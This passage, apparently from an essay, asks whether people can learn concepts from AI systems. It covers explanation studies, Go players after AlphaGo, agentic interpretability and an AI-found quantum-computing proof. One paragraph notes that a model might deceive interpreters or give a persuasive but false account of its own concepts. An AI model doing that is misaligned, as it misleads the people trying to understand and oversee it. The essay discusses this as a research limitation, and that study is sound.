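Ai and colleagues found that explanations helped only within what they call a cognitive window. An explanation has to be short enough for people to learn and easy enough for them to apply in their heads. Participants whose explanations met both conditions did significantly better than people who taught themselves, while those whose explanations didn't meet them did significantly worse. The rules were correct in either case, so an explanation can be completely faithful to what a machine has learned and still leave people less able to use it.

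*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) develops this into a conjecture about the order of lessons. An explanation is harmful if learning it requires searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage, and it doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental effort as a simpler method. People who have learned one concept can use it to state the next one more briefly, which leaves fewer possibilities to search. For example, someone who already knows what a pair is can learn the rule for a win in two moves as a single step.

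These results from a simple game bear directly on the hospital example. The 20,000-term formula is too long to learn and too much work to apply, so a doctor who tried to follow it might recognise fewer of the patients than a colleague who had only read their records. She needs an intermediate concept that makes the rule short, as the pair does in the game, if one exists.

Michie's standard measures whether people perform better, but they might do so with a rule of thumb that only resembles what the machine learned. Passing the test is good evidence that a lesson was useful. To judge whether people grasped the machine's concept, a researcher would also need to see how they handle cases where the rule of thumb and the machine disagree.

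### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players' experience with AI provides evidence on a much larger scale, though nobody designed it as an experiment. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* notes that since 2017 players have had free access to superhuman programs, with interfaces for exploring the programs' choices.

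Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared 750,990 moves by 1,242 professional Go players with a program's preferred moves, before and after such a program became public. They measured how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, and found a significant improvement after the release. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. They concluded that superhuman programs may have improved human decisions, and that the improvement coincided with more moves nobody had played before.

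*How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a 2026 essay by a Go teacher, argues that players' moves have improved because they copy programs, not because they understand the game better. According to the teacher's analysis of the data, all the improvement comes before move 60, where players can reproduce sequences they have memorised from a program. In the middle of the game, where positions are new and the result is often decided, play is no better than it was. Shin and colleagues' finding about novelty doesn't rule out copying, because a professional who copies a program's unusual opening is also playing moves that nobody had played before.

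If this analysis is right, professionals have learned what to play in certain positions but little that they can apply elsewhere, so they lack the most basic mark of grasp. There are other explanations. One reader suggests that the programs' most usable ideas may just be about the opening. Players might understand a program's general preferences well but be unable to act on them later in the game, when good play depends more on long calculations. To decide between these explanations, one could give professionals early positions that no program's published lines cover and see whether they still play better than professionals did before 2016.

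The teacher also describes how easily people overestimate what they have learned. At an online Go school, about half the students had secretly consulted a program in at least one practice game, although there was nothing to win. They told the teacher they had kept control of their play and were using the program to improve. The teacher compares them to mathematics students who could follow each step of a proof or worked exercise but were lost when an exam asked simple questions that their memorised material didn't cover. The teacher acknowledges that these are anecdotes, but they illustrate a risk for anyone who learns from a machine that gives correct answers without reasons. A good move looks obvious once a program has shown it, and a player who agrees with it may be no more likely to find the next one. It therefore matters that Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters on new positions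 instead of asking whether they had understood.

Filan, who challenged people to know everything the best Go program knows, would presumably not accept a memorised opening as progress.

### Teaching as a conversation

Some interpretability researchers now treat teaching as part of their job. *Position* (Ayonrinde, 2025) argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the interpreter and well communicated, and that mechanistic interpretability has concentrated on the first. It proposes concept enrichment, using a model's representations to teach the interpreter new and useful concepts. In one form, pre-explanation learning, the interpreter would learn a concept before receiving an explanation that relies on it. The other, mechanistic Socratic explanation, would presumably use questions and answers about how the model works.

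The AlphaZero study came close to testing pre-explanation learning, but it taught players concepts through puzzles without then using those concepts to explain AlphaZero's moves. Researchers could have added such an explanation and checked whether it made more sense to players who had learned the concept than to people who hadn't done the puzzles. The island game experiments give some reason to expect that it would, since people in them coped best with explanations built from a concept they could already use.

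*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model itself do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, a language model holds a conversation with a person, keeps track of what they know and where they are confused, and takes the initiative in helping them understand it. In the paper's hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It could then introduce a new word for one of its concepts, set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability, and answer questions.

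This would address some weaknesses of the AlphaZero study, whose players had a fixed set of examples and could not ask about them. Schut and colleagues themselves suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. A player who rejected the pawn advance because of Black's reply could have tested that reply immediately.

The same approach could work in the hospital, although the hospital's model doesn't produce language. A separate language model could quiz the doctor on records, check her answers against the feature, and choose the next record based on her mistakes.

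Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a cooperative model, which makes it a poor choice for finding out whether a model is deceiving people, and that a conversation may miss important behaviour that a systematic search would find. As a partial remedy, they suggest questioning the model while altering its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations, so that researchers can compare its explanations with the effects of each change. Even a cooperative model might give a false account of its own concepts. The verbalisers that describe activations in words often give false descriptions, and being taught by a persuasive model with a false account could be worse than not being taught at all.

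It would also be hard to test whether such teaching works. The learner's answers shape the lesson, so researchers can't give two people exactly the same treatment. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of learners for some of this work, but still consider it essential to measure how people do on real tasks. Researchers could still make Michie's comparison by having one group talk to the model while another spends the same time studying examples.

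*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a related question. The researchers had GPT-4o read conversations in which expert teachers responded to children's arithmetic mistakes, and write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then divided 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics among five groups. Some received GPT-4o's steps, some received steps developed in earlier research by interviewing expert tutors, and some received no guidance. The novices' replies were closer to the experts' standard with GPT-4o's steps than with the interview-based steps, provided that GPT-4o had read the conversations first.

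So a model can sometimes describe a skill that the people who have it can't explain, and others can learn from the description. A language model might do the same for the hospital's model by studying how it sorts patients. But this experiment used a human skill, and people already had words for most of what it involved, such as asking a child to try one step again. It doesn't show whether the method would work for a concept that no human has.

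### A proof that people could read

In mathematics, people have recently learned something new from an AI system without any of these methods. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, long an open problem in quantum computing theory, implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had found a proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote that month that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

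They did so by reading it, without having to find a feature in the model's activations or work out what it represented, because a proof contains the reasons for its conclusion. A proof that uses a new concept has to define it in terms readers already know or can look up. An expert can then ask where the argument would fail if one assumption were dropped, or try the same idea on another problem. AlphaZero's moves come without reasons. Its calculated lines show what would happen after each move, but the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common.

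A definition isn't always enough. A proof could define a concept in a thousand lines that no one could understand, like the hospital's formula, and Lean would still accept it. In this case the experts could follow the argument, and they now know why the conjecture is true. But the proof doesn't show them why the model tried that argument rather than another. If a concept that never appears in the proof guided the model, they would have to look for it inside the model.
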